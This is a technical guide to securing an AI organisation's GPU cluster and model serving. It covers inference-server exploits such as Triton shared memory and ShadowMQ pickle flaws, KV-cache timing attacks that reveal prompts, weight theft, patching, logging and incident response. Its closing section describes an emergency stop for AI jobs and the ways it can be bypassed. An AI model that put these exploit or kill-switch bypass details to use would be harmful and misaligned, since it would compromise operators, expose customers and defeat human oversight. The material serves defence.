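The outside customer's files are exempt from these steps while they stay inside the customer's virtual machine. If the organisation later agrees to serve the customer's model on its own nodes, the model has to pass through quarantine first.

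### Draft policy clauses and test

> The asset register lists every place that holds weights or checkpoints, with an access rule, an encryption rule and a deletion date for each. No more than 1 gigabyte a day may leave the zones that hold the organisation's weights, except over routes that the security lead has approved or in transfers that two people have authorised with physical security keys.

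> Nodes outside quarantine load only models, container images and packages that the platform team has approved and signed. The team converts imported weights to a format that cannot run code and records where each file came from.

To test the first clause, an assessor searches all storage for files larger than 10 gigabytes and compares them with the register. The assessor then tries to open a checkpoint from a login node, using the account of a researcher who isn't on the checkpoint's project. Next, the assessor places 2 gigabytes of random data on a serving node and tries to send it out in small pieces over several hours, through the gateway and the transfer servers at the same time. The organisation fails this last test if more than 1 gigabyte arrives in total, or if nobody receives an alert.

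For the second clause, the assessor requests an outside model whose pickle file only creates an empty marker file when loaded. The marker must not appear on any machine outside quarantine, and the original pickle must not reach a team's storage. The assessor also changes one byte of a signed model and tries to load it on a serving node, which should reject it. Then the assessor requests a package version released that morning, which the mirror should not offer.

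## Securing model serving

A deployed model has to answer requests from untrusted users. Each request passes through several programs, and many of the connections between them don't require authentication because the developers expected only trusted machines to connect.

### One request through the serving system

Suppose the example organisation sells access to its 70-billion-parameter model to 20 companies. When a customer's application sends a prompt, the following happens:

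1. The gateway checks the customer's API key, a secret string that identifies the application, and its limits.
2. A router picks one of the four serving nodes, often one that has recently processed the same opening text.
3. On that node, an inference server such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton splits the prompt into tokens and groups it with other waiting requests.
4. The inference server passes the work to the GPU workers, usually one process per GPU. Each worker holds part of the weights.
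5. The workers save intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so that they don't have to compute them again.
6. The answer returns through the gateway a few tokens at a time.

| Component | What an intruder gains | Connections built for a trusted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' keys and prompts, and any keys for outside AI providers | Administration pages |
| Router | Prompts and the addresses of the inference servers | Links to the inference servers, often unencrypted |
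| Inference server | Prompts, answers and control of the model | Its web interface, which often has no login unless the operator adds one |
| GPU workers | The weights | Message sockets and shared memory |
| KV cache | Data computed from customers' prompts | The port of a separate cache server |

Only the gateway should be reachable from the internet. Some gateways do much more than check keys, such as one PyTorch describes that also prepares images for the model and runs the model's tool calls. Such a gateway processes untrusted files on the same machine that holds customers' keys, so an organisation that doesn't need these features should leave them off. Monitoring ports are easy to overlook. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 servers published GPU measurements on the internet without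 requiring a login.

### How an error message led to control of Triton

Triton uses a separate component, called a backend, for each kind of model. Several other backends also use the Python backend, so many installations run it even though their operators didn't choose it. The Python backend consists of two processes that exchange messages through a region of shared memory. Triton relied on outsiders not knowing the region's long, random name.

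Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker with no account could take over the server in three steps:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. It fails, and the error message includes the full name of the private memory region.
2. Triton lets a program on the same machine pass data through shared memory by giving the name of a region. Triton didn't check who owned the region, so the attacker could register the private one. Ordinary requests could then read and write the backend's internal data.
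3. By corrupting that data or inserting false messages, the attacker can make the server run code. Wiz withheld the details of this step.

An intruder could use the flaws to steal the model, read customers' prompts or change the answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported them.

Researchers found other serious flaws in Triton that summer. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two, both with a severity of 9.8, that a remote attacker could use to crash the service. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers another in Triton's internal messaging that, combined with other flaws, let an attacker run code as root.

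A strict gateway would have blocked Wiz's attack at two points. It could have replaced Triton's detailed error with a general one and refused the request to register shared memory. Remote customers have no use for that feature, because the memory has to be on the server. The gateway should therefore forward only the few web paths that customers need.

### ShadowMQ and the copied code

Inference servers and their workers often communicate through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. One ZeroMQ function for Python unpacks each message with pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. If a server uses this function on a socket that doesn't require authentication, anyone who can connect to the socket can run commands on the server.

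*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces this mistake through several projects. Oligo first found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers.

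The projects responded differently. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. NVIDIA kept pickle but added a check that the sender holds a shared key. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. When Lumelsky wrote in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had not been fixed.

The same mistake kept appearing in 2026. CERT/CC disclosed two such flaws in SGLang in March and a third in May. Version 0.5.10 fixed the first two. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), the affected scheduler accepts connections from every network by default. In July, CERT/CC reported a fourth flaw, in a backup feature for large models. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle by then, but it was still on by default. Operators can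 turn pickle off by setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to false.

Less well-known projects had the problem too, including KTransformers (OSV, *CVE-2026-26210*, 2026) and AMD's AITER library (Averlon, *CVE-2026-49121*). An attacker could exploit LMDeploy without reaching its internal socket. Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) explains that a web request could specify the address the server connected to, and the server would then deserialize whatever that address sent.

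The most serious flaw for vLLM users was in LMCache, a separate program that stores KV caches and can share them between servers. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an attacker could run commands by sending one message to LMCache's cache server. The server listens only on its own machine by default, but LMCache's example Kubernetes deployment opened it to every network, and the official containers run it as root. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 as the fix, about nine days after the flaw became public.

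### Flaws that pass through the gateway

| Flaw | How an attacker uses it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 (severity 9.8) | Sends a crafted video address in a request | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 (critical) | Gets the operator to load a malicious model | 0.14.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and 3060 | Sends a message to an internal port | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | Sends a message to the scheduler's port | None at disclosure in May |
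| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 (severity 9.8) | Sends a message to the cache server | 0.5.6 |

Network rules stop most outsiders from using the last three but not the first, because that attack arrives in what looks like an ordinary request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the crafted address makes vLLM reveal where it keeps data in memory. The attacker then overflows a buffer and uses that information to run code. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the flaw, but a detailed technical account was already public.

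Requiring a login at the gateway reduces the possible attackers from everyone on the internet to the 20 customers and anyone who steals their keys. The organisation should also turn off video input if its model doesn't need it. The serving nodes in the example have no route to the internet, so they can't fetch a video from an attacker's website, but some servers also accept video inside the request.

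In the second vLLM flaw, the danger comes from the model. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* describes how vLLM ran Python code from a model's folder at startup without checking the "trust_remote_code" option. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* similarly describes how vLLM always turned the option on for two families of models, whatever the user had chosen. Removing unneeded code during quarantine protects against both flaws because it works even if the inference server fails to apply its settings.

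### Rules for the serving nodes

The organisation should assume that someone will eventually take over an inference server, and limit what that person can do next.

- **No direct access.** Inference servers accept connections only from the router, and workers and caches only from their own inference server. Switches enforce this, not the nodes' own firewalls. For LMCache, JFrog, which found the flaw, warns that a firewall reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since any machine that can still connect can run code.
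- **Login at the gateway.** The gateway authenticates every request and then identifies itself to the inference server with its own certificate. A job elsewhere in the cluster therefore can't pretend to be the gateway.
- **Separate identities.** Serving and training use different service accounts, so an intruder on an inference server can't open checkpoints or training data.
- **Read-only weights.** The node mounts the approved model read-only, and the inference server runs as an ordinary user. An intruder can then change the copy in memory, but not the one that other nodes will load.

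The serving account needs access to the model registry only while a node loads the model. The platform can revoke that access afterwards and restore it at the next restart. This stops an intruder from downloading the other approved models, but it doesn't protect the copy in GPU memory.

These rules slow serving only slightly. Encrypting text between the gateway and the serving nodes adds little overhead because prompts and answers are small. Traffic between workers is much heavier, so a model that fits on one node is easier to secure than one spread over several. The example organisation's model fits on one node, so its workers need no sockets that other machines can reach.

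### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

The KV cache can leak information between customers without a break-in. The values it stores for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains that two prompts with the same opening therefore produce the same values for that opening, so a server can compute them once and use them for both customers. The second customer's answer then starts sooner, and from this the customer can infer that someone else recently sent the same opening.

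*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of this risk in systems that serve several customers. Its attack, PromptPeek, mainly observes the order of the answers, not their speed. Some schedulers give priority to requests that share the most text with the cache. The attacker sends a guess among dummy requests and checks whether it is answered ahead of its turn. A correct guess becomes the start of the next one, so the attacker can reconstruct a prompt piece by piece. Wu and colleagues tested the attack in three scenarios, with different amounts of prior knowledge for the attacker.

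Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that a server can't hide its use of cached text by delaying the answer for as long as it would have taken without the cache. An inference server starts the next batch as soon as the last one ends, so if it skips some work for one request, every request queued behind it also finishes sooner. On an idle L40S GPU, finding 1,024 tokens in the cache made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

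The attacker therefore sends a group of short requests before and after the guess, and times those instead. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. From a single guess, the attacker could tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an "advantage" of at least 0.98. Advantage is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so 0.98 could mean 99% correct detections and 1% false alarms.

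This version of the attack can only confirm a text that the attacker already suspects, but it is still useful against standard documents with one unknown detail. A competitor could try the names of ten possible takeover targets in a standard contract, one at a time, and find out which version a law firm had sent to the model.

Random delays have to be long to solve the problem. When Sun and Xiao tested the 20 milliseconds of noise proposed in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98. Cutting it to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Rate limits help only a little, because an attacker can read a 1,024-token text with 51 requests in about 76 milliseconds and can spread those requests over several accounts.

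*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only part of the cache. Sun and Xiao object to this kind of defence because attackers can still detect whatever text remains shared. They also prove, more generally, that any benefit customers can notice from one another's cached text reveals some information.

### What separate caches cost

The reliable solution is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM has supported this since version 0.9 through a "salt", a value that the server mixes into the labels of cached text so that requests with different salts never share results. The gateway should choose a secret random salt for each customer and discard any that the customer sends. Discarding customers' salts also guards against a flaw that The Hacker News describes, in which a malformed salt could crash versions of vLLM before 0.30.0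 if they used LMCache's separate cache server.

The extra memory needed for separate caches depends on how much text customers have in common. Suppose the organisation puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every prompt. In a common design for a model of this size, each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes of cache, so the instructions need about 0.66 gigabytes. Separate copies for 20 customers need about 13 gigabytes. If a serving node has eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, about 500 gigabytes remain after it loads the weights, and the copies take up less than 3% of the remaining memory.

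With 10,000 small customers, the server would need about 6.5 terabytes to store the copies and would have to discard most of the copies. A customer who sends one request an hour would then usually wait for the server to process the instructions again. Customers who mostly send their own documents lose almost nothing, because they had little text to share.

Separating caches by customer does not protect users from one another when a customer resells access, because all of the reseller's users share one cache. The gateway can separate these users by combining a user label with the customer's salt. Only the reseller knows which users distrust one another, so the contract should make it responsible for sending the label.

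A separate cache server needs its own access checks, because salts don't help if someone can read the cache directly. The Hacker News reports claims by one GitHub user that LMCache gave access to different tenants' cached data without a login. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed the claims as of early October.

### CloakLM and copying weights from GPU memory

Some attackers try to copy the weights from GPU memory without going through the inference server. A compromised machine nearby might read the GPU's memory over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU, or someone in the data centre might attach a device that records traffic on that link. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that serving software makes such a copy easy to use because it stores a model's layers in order, in large unbroken blocks.

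CloakLM, software proposed in June 2026, scrambles this arrangement. It loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over two-megabyte pages of GPU memory, and it can move them again later. It also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow down copying. The inference server has a map of the pages, so it can still find the weights.

Without CloakLM, researchers could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy within about eight hours, but they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when CloakLM was in use. Dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

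| Cost of CloakLM | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Time to process prompts and produce tokens | No measurable increase |
| Moving the pages once | About 1.5 seconds per GPU |
| Extra loading time | 9.1 seconds for 8 billion parameters, 35.5 for 30 billion |

At the same rate, loading the example organisation's model would take about 80 seconds longer. That is acceptable for a server that runs for weeks, but inconvenient for one that starts whenever demand rises.

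The evidence is still limited. Jain and colleagues simulated the recording device in software and tested that attack on a small image classifier. They also used attacks that rely on an orderly layout. Each page still contains about a million intact weights, so a thief who knows about CloakLM might sort the pages by their contents. This would probably be easiest for a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the thief could compare each page with the public original.

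CloakLM also assumes that the host's software is trustworthy. It doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the inference server through Triton, vLLM or LMCache, because that server has the map. Confidential computing protects against a wider range of attackers, but Jain and colleagues note that it controls access to GPU memory without encrypting its contents, and they cite slowdowns of roughly 10% to 20%. CloakLM is worth testing on rented nodes where confidential computing isn't available, but there isn't enough evidence to require it in a policy.

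### Stolen keys and stolen capacity

A thief with a customer's API key can profit from a model without its weights, by using it at the customer's expense or reselling access. The requests look normal because they come with a valid key. The thief also shares the customer's cache and can use it to test guesses about the customer's prompts.

Gateways are attractive targets because they hold many keys in one place. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* covers two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that the security company Check Point described in October 2026. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway. The other let a user redirect a request, along with the organisation's key for an AI provider, to a server the user controlled. Check Point told TechRadar that such keys give "direct, billable access" with no further login (*Security flaws found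 in top open source AI gateway*).

Version 1.83.9 fixed both flaws. *LiteLLM*, an entry in Pentest-Tools' scanner catalogue, reports that CISA knows attackers are exploiting a third, CVE-2026-42271. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* relays Check Point's advice to test whether limits on user roles are enforced, because the restrictions LiteLLM enforced did not match its settings.

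The example organisation serves its own models, so its gateway doesn't need keys for outside providers. The gateway also doesn't need to open connections to the internet, since it only answers connections from customers. Blocking new outbound connections would therefore have stopped the redirection. The administration pages belong in the management zone.

The four serving nodes have 32 GPUs, which provide 5,376 GPU-hours a week. At $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, a thief who used all of it would take $16,100 to $21,500 worth of computing a week, and paying customers would get slow answers or none. A limit of 5% of capacity per customer, an even share for 20 customers, would reduce the theft to $810 to $1,080 a week.

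A stolen key for an outside provider is more dangerous than one for a self-hosted model because the organisation's own hardware doesn't limit the thief's usage. The bill can keep growing until it reaches the provider's spending limit, so the organisation should set that limit itself.

Usage limits should apply to tokens as well as requests, because one request with a 100,000-token document can cost more to serve than a hundred short questions. Each customer needs a limit per minute, a maximum number of simultaneous requests and a weekly budget. Google Cloud also suggests alerts on tokens used per session and on sudden increases in new sessions.

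Customers' keys should expire after a set period, such as 90 days, and work only from the customer's network addresses where these are stable. Each customer should be able to hold two valid keys at once, so that it can replace one without interrupting service. The gateway needs to store only a cryptographic hash of each key, so that someone who copies its database can't use the keys.

### Draft policy clauses and test

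Customers reach models only through the gateway, which authenticates every request and enforces each customer's limits on tokens, simultaneous requests and weekly use. Inference servers, GPU workers and caches accept connections only from the components listed for them in the asset register.

Serving runs under its own identity, which can read approved weights but can't change them or open training data. Customers who must not see one another's prompts do not share a KV cache.

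To test the first clause, an assessor scans the serving nodes from the internet, from a login node and from a job on team A's node. No port should respond, including monitoring ports and LMCache's usual port, 5555. The assessor then requests a model's administration path through the gateway, which should refuse the request. The assessor also sends an oversized prompt through the gateway, which should return an error without internal details. Finally, the assessor uses one test key from two places at once until the key exceeds each limit. The gateway should count usage from both places together and reject the excess.

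For the second clause, the assessor opens a command line on a serving node under the serving identity, then tries to change a weight file and open a checkpoint. Both attempts should fail. To test the cache, the assessor sends a random 4,000-token text from one test account, then sends the same text and a new text of the same length from a second account. Across 50 rounds with different texts, the first token should arrive equally fast for repeated and new texts. The assessor also checks in the server's settings that the two accounts have different salts, because a busy server can hide a timing difference.

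## Patching, monitoring and incident response around long jobs

Serious flaws in drivers, kernels and firmware are likely to become known during a 30-day training run, and fixing most of them means stopping the run. The training team wants to postpone every stop, while the security lead wants every fix installed immediately. They can settle the dispute more easily once both know how much time and money a stop takes.

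### What a stop costs

The run in the example uses 448 GPUs, saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 20 minutes to restart. An unplanned stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 224 GPU-hours, and the restart takes another 149, for a total of 373. A stop just after a checkpoint loses only the restart time. If the training program can save a checkpoint on request, the team doesn't have to wait for the next hourly one.

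Suppose that installing the fixes, rebooting and checking a node takes 40 minutes, and that administrators update all 56 nodes at once. The GPUs stand idle for an hour in all, a loss of 448 GPU-hours, worth about $1,300 to $1,800 at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour. One such stop every two weeks lengthens the run by 0.3%.

If an intrusion on day 15 forced the team to discard the run, the team would lose 360 hours of work on the same GPUs. A one-hour stop is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 360, and by day 30 the threshold falls to 1 in 720. Counting the possible theft of the weights would lower it further. The time lost to each stop is a good reason to install several patches at once, but it doesn't justify going a month without any.

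NIST's guide to patch planning describes patching as preventive maintenance, according to Executive Gov, and patching on a fixed date every two weeks fits that approach. When a broken GPU stops the run between those dates, the team can also install any pending patches, which adds 40 minutes of downtime.

### Deadlines by severity and by who can run code

Guo and colleagues leave patch deadlines to each organisation and suggest setting them by zone. Zones are too coarse for the example cluster, because the outside customer's node and the training nodes are both in the computing zone. To exploit most of the flaws that threaten a GPU host, an attacker must run code on it, so the deadline should also depend on who can put code there.

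The periods below are a matter of judgement and run from the day a fix is available. "Serious" means a severity score of 7.0 or more.

| Machines | Who can put code or data there | Attacks under way, or a working method public | Other serious flaws | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's node, nodes of teams A, B and C | The customer; researchers who use public packages | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
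| Login nodes, gateway, scheduler, BMCs | Users and administrators; strangers reach the gateway | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| Serving nodes | Nobody submits jobs, but strangers' prompts arrive | 48 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| 56 training nodes | The training team, with approved images | 3 days | 14 days, at the next planned stop | End of the run, or 45 days |

A flaw can move to a stricter column after its fix comes out. The shorter period starts that day, unless the original deadline comes first. Wiz published the NVIDIAScape method two days after NVIDIA's fix, so an operator with five days left to patch would then have had only one day. If no fix exists, the team applies a workaround within the same period or stops accepting new images on the affected nodes.

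Administrators can meet the patching deadlines for the shared nodes only if jobs there are short. A limit of three days per job lets them drain any node well within a week. To meet a 24-hour deadline, they have to end jobs early, and tenants should know that in advance. The customer runs its own driver inside its virtual machine, so its contract needs to include the same deadlines.

The team also has to hear about flaws in time. Guo and colleagues warn that alerts about high-performance systems may not circulate widely, and advise operators to subscribe to each vendor's channel. Scanning needn't slow the cluster, since they consider it enough to scan one node where many are identical, or one copy of the image where nodes have no disks. *Pragmatic Security Audits*, a paper from Los Alamos, describes scanning a supercomputer with standard tools and ranking the findings by risk, so that administrators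 fix high-threat targets first.

### Updating without breaking the run

Some fixes don't require stopping a job. The container toolkit acts when a container starts, so administrators can usually replace it to fix a flaw like NVIDIAScape while training continues.

| Component | What has to stop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Container toolkit, on the host | Usually nothing; new containers use the new version | New containers fail to find the GPU |
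| GPU driver, on the host | Every program using the node's GPUs | Too old for the framework, or mismatched with the software that manages NVLink switches |
| Linux kernel | The whole node, unless the vendor offers live patches | The GPU driver no longer loads |
| Firmware | The whole node, sometimes with a full power cycle | A failed update disables the device |
| Framework such as PyTorch, in the container | The job | Old checkpoints don't load, or results change |

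A framework is built for a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and each CUDA version needs a minimum driver version. Newer drivers normally run older CUDA programs, so it is safer to update the driver first. The framework should stay the same throughout a run unless it has a flaw that an attacker could reach.

Patches can cause harm. Victoria Pillitteri, who led a recent revision of NIST's control catalogue, said one aim was "minimizing the risk of a patch creating unintended consequences", according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security*. Guo and colleagues concede that a full-size test system is often impractical, and suggest focusing tests for the computing zone on performance.

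In the example, the team can use the spare node as the test system. The team installs the new versions there, trains a small model from a saved checkpoint for a few hundred steps, and compares speed and error with the old versions. This won't reveal problems that appear only across many nodes, so the team should keep the old system image ready. A rollback would take about another hour.

Rolling updates, in which administrators service one node at a time, suit the 8 shared nodes. Once their jobs have ended, updating all eight takes about five and a half hours, at 40 minutes each. Guo and colleagues note that administrators can run such upgrades as jobs through the scheduler, which then keeps users' work off the node. The spare can replace a serving node while that node is down.

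A rolling update would be a mistake on the training nodes. Every training step needs all 56 nodes, so replacing them one by one would mean 56 restarts and use about 8,400 GPU-hours, compared with 448 for updating them together.

### What to log, and where

Between patches, the organisation depends on detecting intruders. The most useful records come from a few central places, and collecting them adds almost no load to the nodes.

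| Record | Source | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Job submissions: account, script, nodes, GPUs, times | Scheduler | A stolen account, and who held a GPU when |
| Fingerprint of each container image | Scheduler or container software | Every job that ran a bad image |
| Administrative actions, including BMC commands | Bastion host, control plane, BMCs | Someone weakening a control |
| Changes to partitions, ports and traffic copying | Switches, subnet manager | A node joining the wrong network |
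| Bulk reads of weights, and requests for their keys | Storage servers, registry, key service | Copying of the model |
| GPU memory, power and errors | Driver, BMCs, rack power meters | Programs the scheduler didn't start |

Alerts on bulk reads should check that each full read of the weights matches a model load, a training restart, a backup or an approved request.

All these records should use the same clock and the same names for nodes and jobs, or investigators will spend hours matching them up. NIST has added a control on logging syntax to its catalogue, according to Executive Gov. The records should go to a central server that nodes can add to but not edit. Guo and colleagues advise watching the server's capacity, because log volumes can jump unexpectedly and an overflowing log system can cause further failures.

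They also suggest basing how long records are kept on how sensitive and useful they are. The example organisation could keep job, image and administrative records for a year and detailed node logs for a month. A year is not excessive, since Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August 2026.

### Comparing GPUs with the scheduler's records

A GPU with no job should hold almost no data and draw little power. An H100 in a large server draws up to 700 watts under load and perhaps a tenth of that at rest. If the scheduler lists a GPU as free but it holds 20 gigabytes or draws 600 watts for more than five minutes, someone should investigate. In ShadowRay 2.0, a miner that did not show up on the dashboard was detectable from the GPU memory it occupied.

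Ten readings from each of the 512 GPUs every ten seconds add up to 44 million values a day. At 16 bytes each, that is about 700 megabytes a day, which an ordinary log server can store.

A cryptocurrency miner inside a legitimate job is harder to find, because the job is expected to use power. The team can compare the job with its earlier runs or look for slower steps. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, advertises a system that monitors for rising memory errors, repeated driver faults and sudden changes in the time GPUs take to exchange results. Operators collect these signals to find broken hardware, but a Rowhammer attack can also cause memory errors, and a miner can also slow the exchanges.

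CoreWeave's system automatically takes suspect nodes out of service and starts recovery. If an operator's own recovery process includes a reset, the reset can destroy evidence of an attack, so a person should review any node with a security alert before recovery starts.

### Why security agents slow training

Many organisations install a security agent, a program that watches files and processes, on every server. On a training node, even a small interruption can delay the whole job because every GPU waits for the slowest one.

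If the agent wakes once a minute and delays its node by a tenth of a second, a single server loses 0.17% of its time. But in a training run on 56 nodes with five-second steps, where the agents wake at random moments, about 99% of steps include at least one interruption. The run then loses a tenth of a second in nearly every step, or about 2% of its time. Over 30 days, that is about 6,400 GPU-hours, the same as 14 maintenance stops.

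Waking all the agents at the same moment brings the loss back to about 0.17%. The team can also confine the agent to a processor core that training doesn't use. The team should measure an agent's effect before removing it, for the same reason it measures the effect of encryption.

BMCs and rack meters report power, switches count traffic, and storage servers record reads, all without using the node's main processor. An intruder with root on the node can alter what the driver reports, but would find these outside sources harder to falsify. They are less precise than the driver. A rack meter will show a supposedly idle node drawing six kilowatts, but not one extra GPU in use on a busy node, and memory use normally has to come from the driver.

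For the example cluster, a short list of audit rules and a light program that reads GPU memory are enough on the training nodes. The shared nodes should have a full agent, since their tenants' jobs don't wait for one another.

### Responding to a hidden miner

Suppose that at two in the morning an alert shows a GPU on team A's node holding 20 gigabytes and drawing 600 watts, with no job assigned. The person on duty first checks whether a program has simply outlived its job, which happens often. If the program is unfamiliar, the response is as follows:

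1. Close the node to new jobs and block its traffic at the switch, except for the investigators' connection. Draining isn't enough, because the miner would keep running.
2. Leave the miner running while someone copies the evidence. An extra hour on one GPU costs $3 to $4. The copy should include the list of processes, their open connections, scheduled tasks and login keys. Miners often delete their own program file, but on Linux investigators can still recover it while the process is alive.
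3. Search the other nodes for the same file, login key and outside address. Remove the miner everywhere at once, or a copy left on one node could spread back to the rest.
4. Find the job or account that started it, revoke its credentials, and replace every secret the program could read.
5. Rebuild the node through the handover procedure, and tell team A which of its files and keys were exposed.

The fourth step matters most, because a miner may be only the visible part of a larger theft. The team has less time for the second step on a training node, where a miner can slow the whole run. It should copy what it can within minutes and then stop the run.

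### Responding to a suspected container escape

Suppose teams A and B share a virtual machine, and team C has its own on the same node. Seconds after a job starts from a public image, a program running as root appears outside any container in the shared virtual machine. The intruder may already have team A's and team B's data, so a fast response matters more than it does with a cryptocurrency miner.

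To isolate the virtual machine, the person on duty pauses it and disconnects its network and storage at the hypervisor. Team C can keep working unless something suggests that the intruder reached the host. In that case, they disconnect the whole node from every network except a separate one for investigators, and treat team C as exposed too.

Before resetting a node, the response team saves the data that a restart would erase. A restart clears main memory and GPU memory, and ends running programs and open connections. It also makes the local disks unreadable in practice, because the node loses their encryption key. The hypervisor can copy the virtual machine's main memory from outside, which takes under two minutes for 500 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes per second, but it usually can't copy GPU memory. Recent NVIDIA drivers can suspend a program and move its GPU data into main memory. This requires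 running commands on a machine the intruder may control, so it should come after the first copy. The team also switches off automatic repairs and the deletion of old checkpoints.

Before the team rotates credentials, the platform must stop renewing the old job identities, or the intruder could receive fresh ones every hour. The team then revokes the credentials of every job on that kernel, the node's own identity, and any keys in home directories that the node could read. It issues replacements only to clean machines. If the intruder reached the host, the team also changes the BMC password.

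**Rebuild.** Teams A and B move to the spare node. The old one goes through the full handover, and the team rewrites its firmware if the intruder had root on the host. Before reopening the node, the team should know how the escape worked, or the same image may repeat it. (NIST's catalogue also has a new control on root cause analysis, according to Executive Gov.)

Tenant teams A and B should be notified within hours, before the investigation ends. The notice should give the node, the period of possible access, the data the intruder could have reached and the keys to replace. If team C's personal data was exposed, a legal deadline may also apply. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to inform the regulator. The outside customer was on another node, but it should also be notified if the intruder reached anything it shares with the teams, such as the scheduler.

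### Which checkpoints to trust

After an escape, someone has to decide whether the main training run can continue. An altered checkpoint could carry a backdoor into the finished model, and good test scores wouldn't rule that out. The answer depends on what the intruder could reach:

- If the compromised node had no route to the checkpoints, the run can continue.
- If the intruder could write to the storage but never had the run's encryption key, altered files will fail the authentication check. The team should also confirm the step number, because an intruder could put back an old but genuine file.
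- If the intruder had the key, or root on a training node, every checkpoint since the earliest sign of the intrusion is suspect.

In the last case, the team returns to a checkpoint from before that date and compares its fingerprint with a record kept outside the cluster. If the intrusion began six days before anyone noticed, and only one checkpoint remains from each earlier day, the team could lose up to seven days of training, or about 75,000 GPU-hours ($226,000 to $301,000).

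The intrusion may have begun before the first known sign, since intruders can hide earlier ones. Going back an extra day means repeating another 10,752 GPU-hours of training. The model's owner should work with the security lead to decide how far back to go, because the training team will be under pressure to accept the newest checkpoint. The suspect files stay in separate storage as evidence.

### Emergency stop

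Some situations, such as a model running code outside its permitted environment, can't wait for an investigation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how to stop a running job through Control Room. Each job gets a unique identifier from Control Room and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitor or a person marks it as terminated in Control Room, and the engines then refuse its requests. There is a delay because the engines cache and reuse the results of recent permission checks. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

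OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research jobs change constantly and may contain bugs. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other programs can keep running after the model stops. A script that the model has already started could therefore continue. A job that loads the weights in its own program would avoid the check, and OpenAI searches continuously for unauthorised engines.

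The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. In OpenAI's DNS incident in September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert after about three minutes. The run still continued for hours because, according to CIOL, staff were unsure whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically, a confusion that a faster switch would not have removed.

Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The example organisation can adopt a stricter rule, because mistakenly stopping the main run would waste only about 373 GPU-hours if it restarts promptly. For jobs in which a model can run code, responders should stop the job before discussing the alert.

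| Action | Who may order it | Target | What it leaves or destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse further model output | Person on duty, or the monitor automatically | 1 minute | Programs the model has started keep running |
| Pause the job and block its network | Person on duty | 5 minutes | Keeps memory for investigators |
| End the job through the scheduler | Person on duty | 5 minutes | Loses memory and work since the last checkpoint |
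| Cut power through the BMC | Person on duty, if the other actions fail | 10 minutes | Destroys everything in memory |

The main training run reads fixed text and makes no requests to an inference engine, so only the last three actions apply to it. Cutting power is also the way to stop a node whose software no longer responds to commands. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 for building stop mechanisms into the hardware because software safeguards rely on the hardware working as expected.

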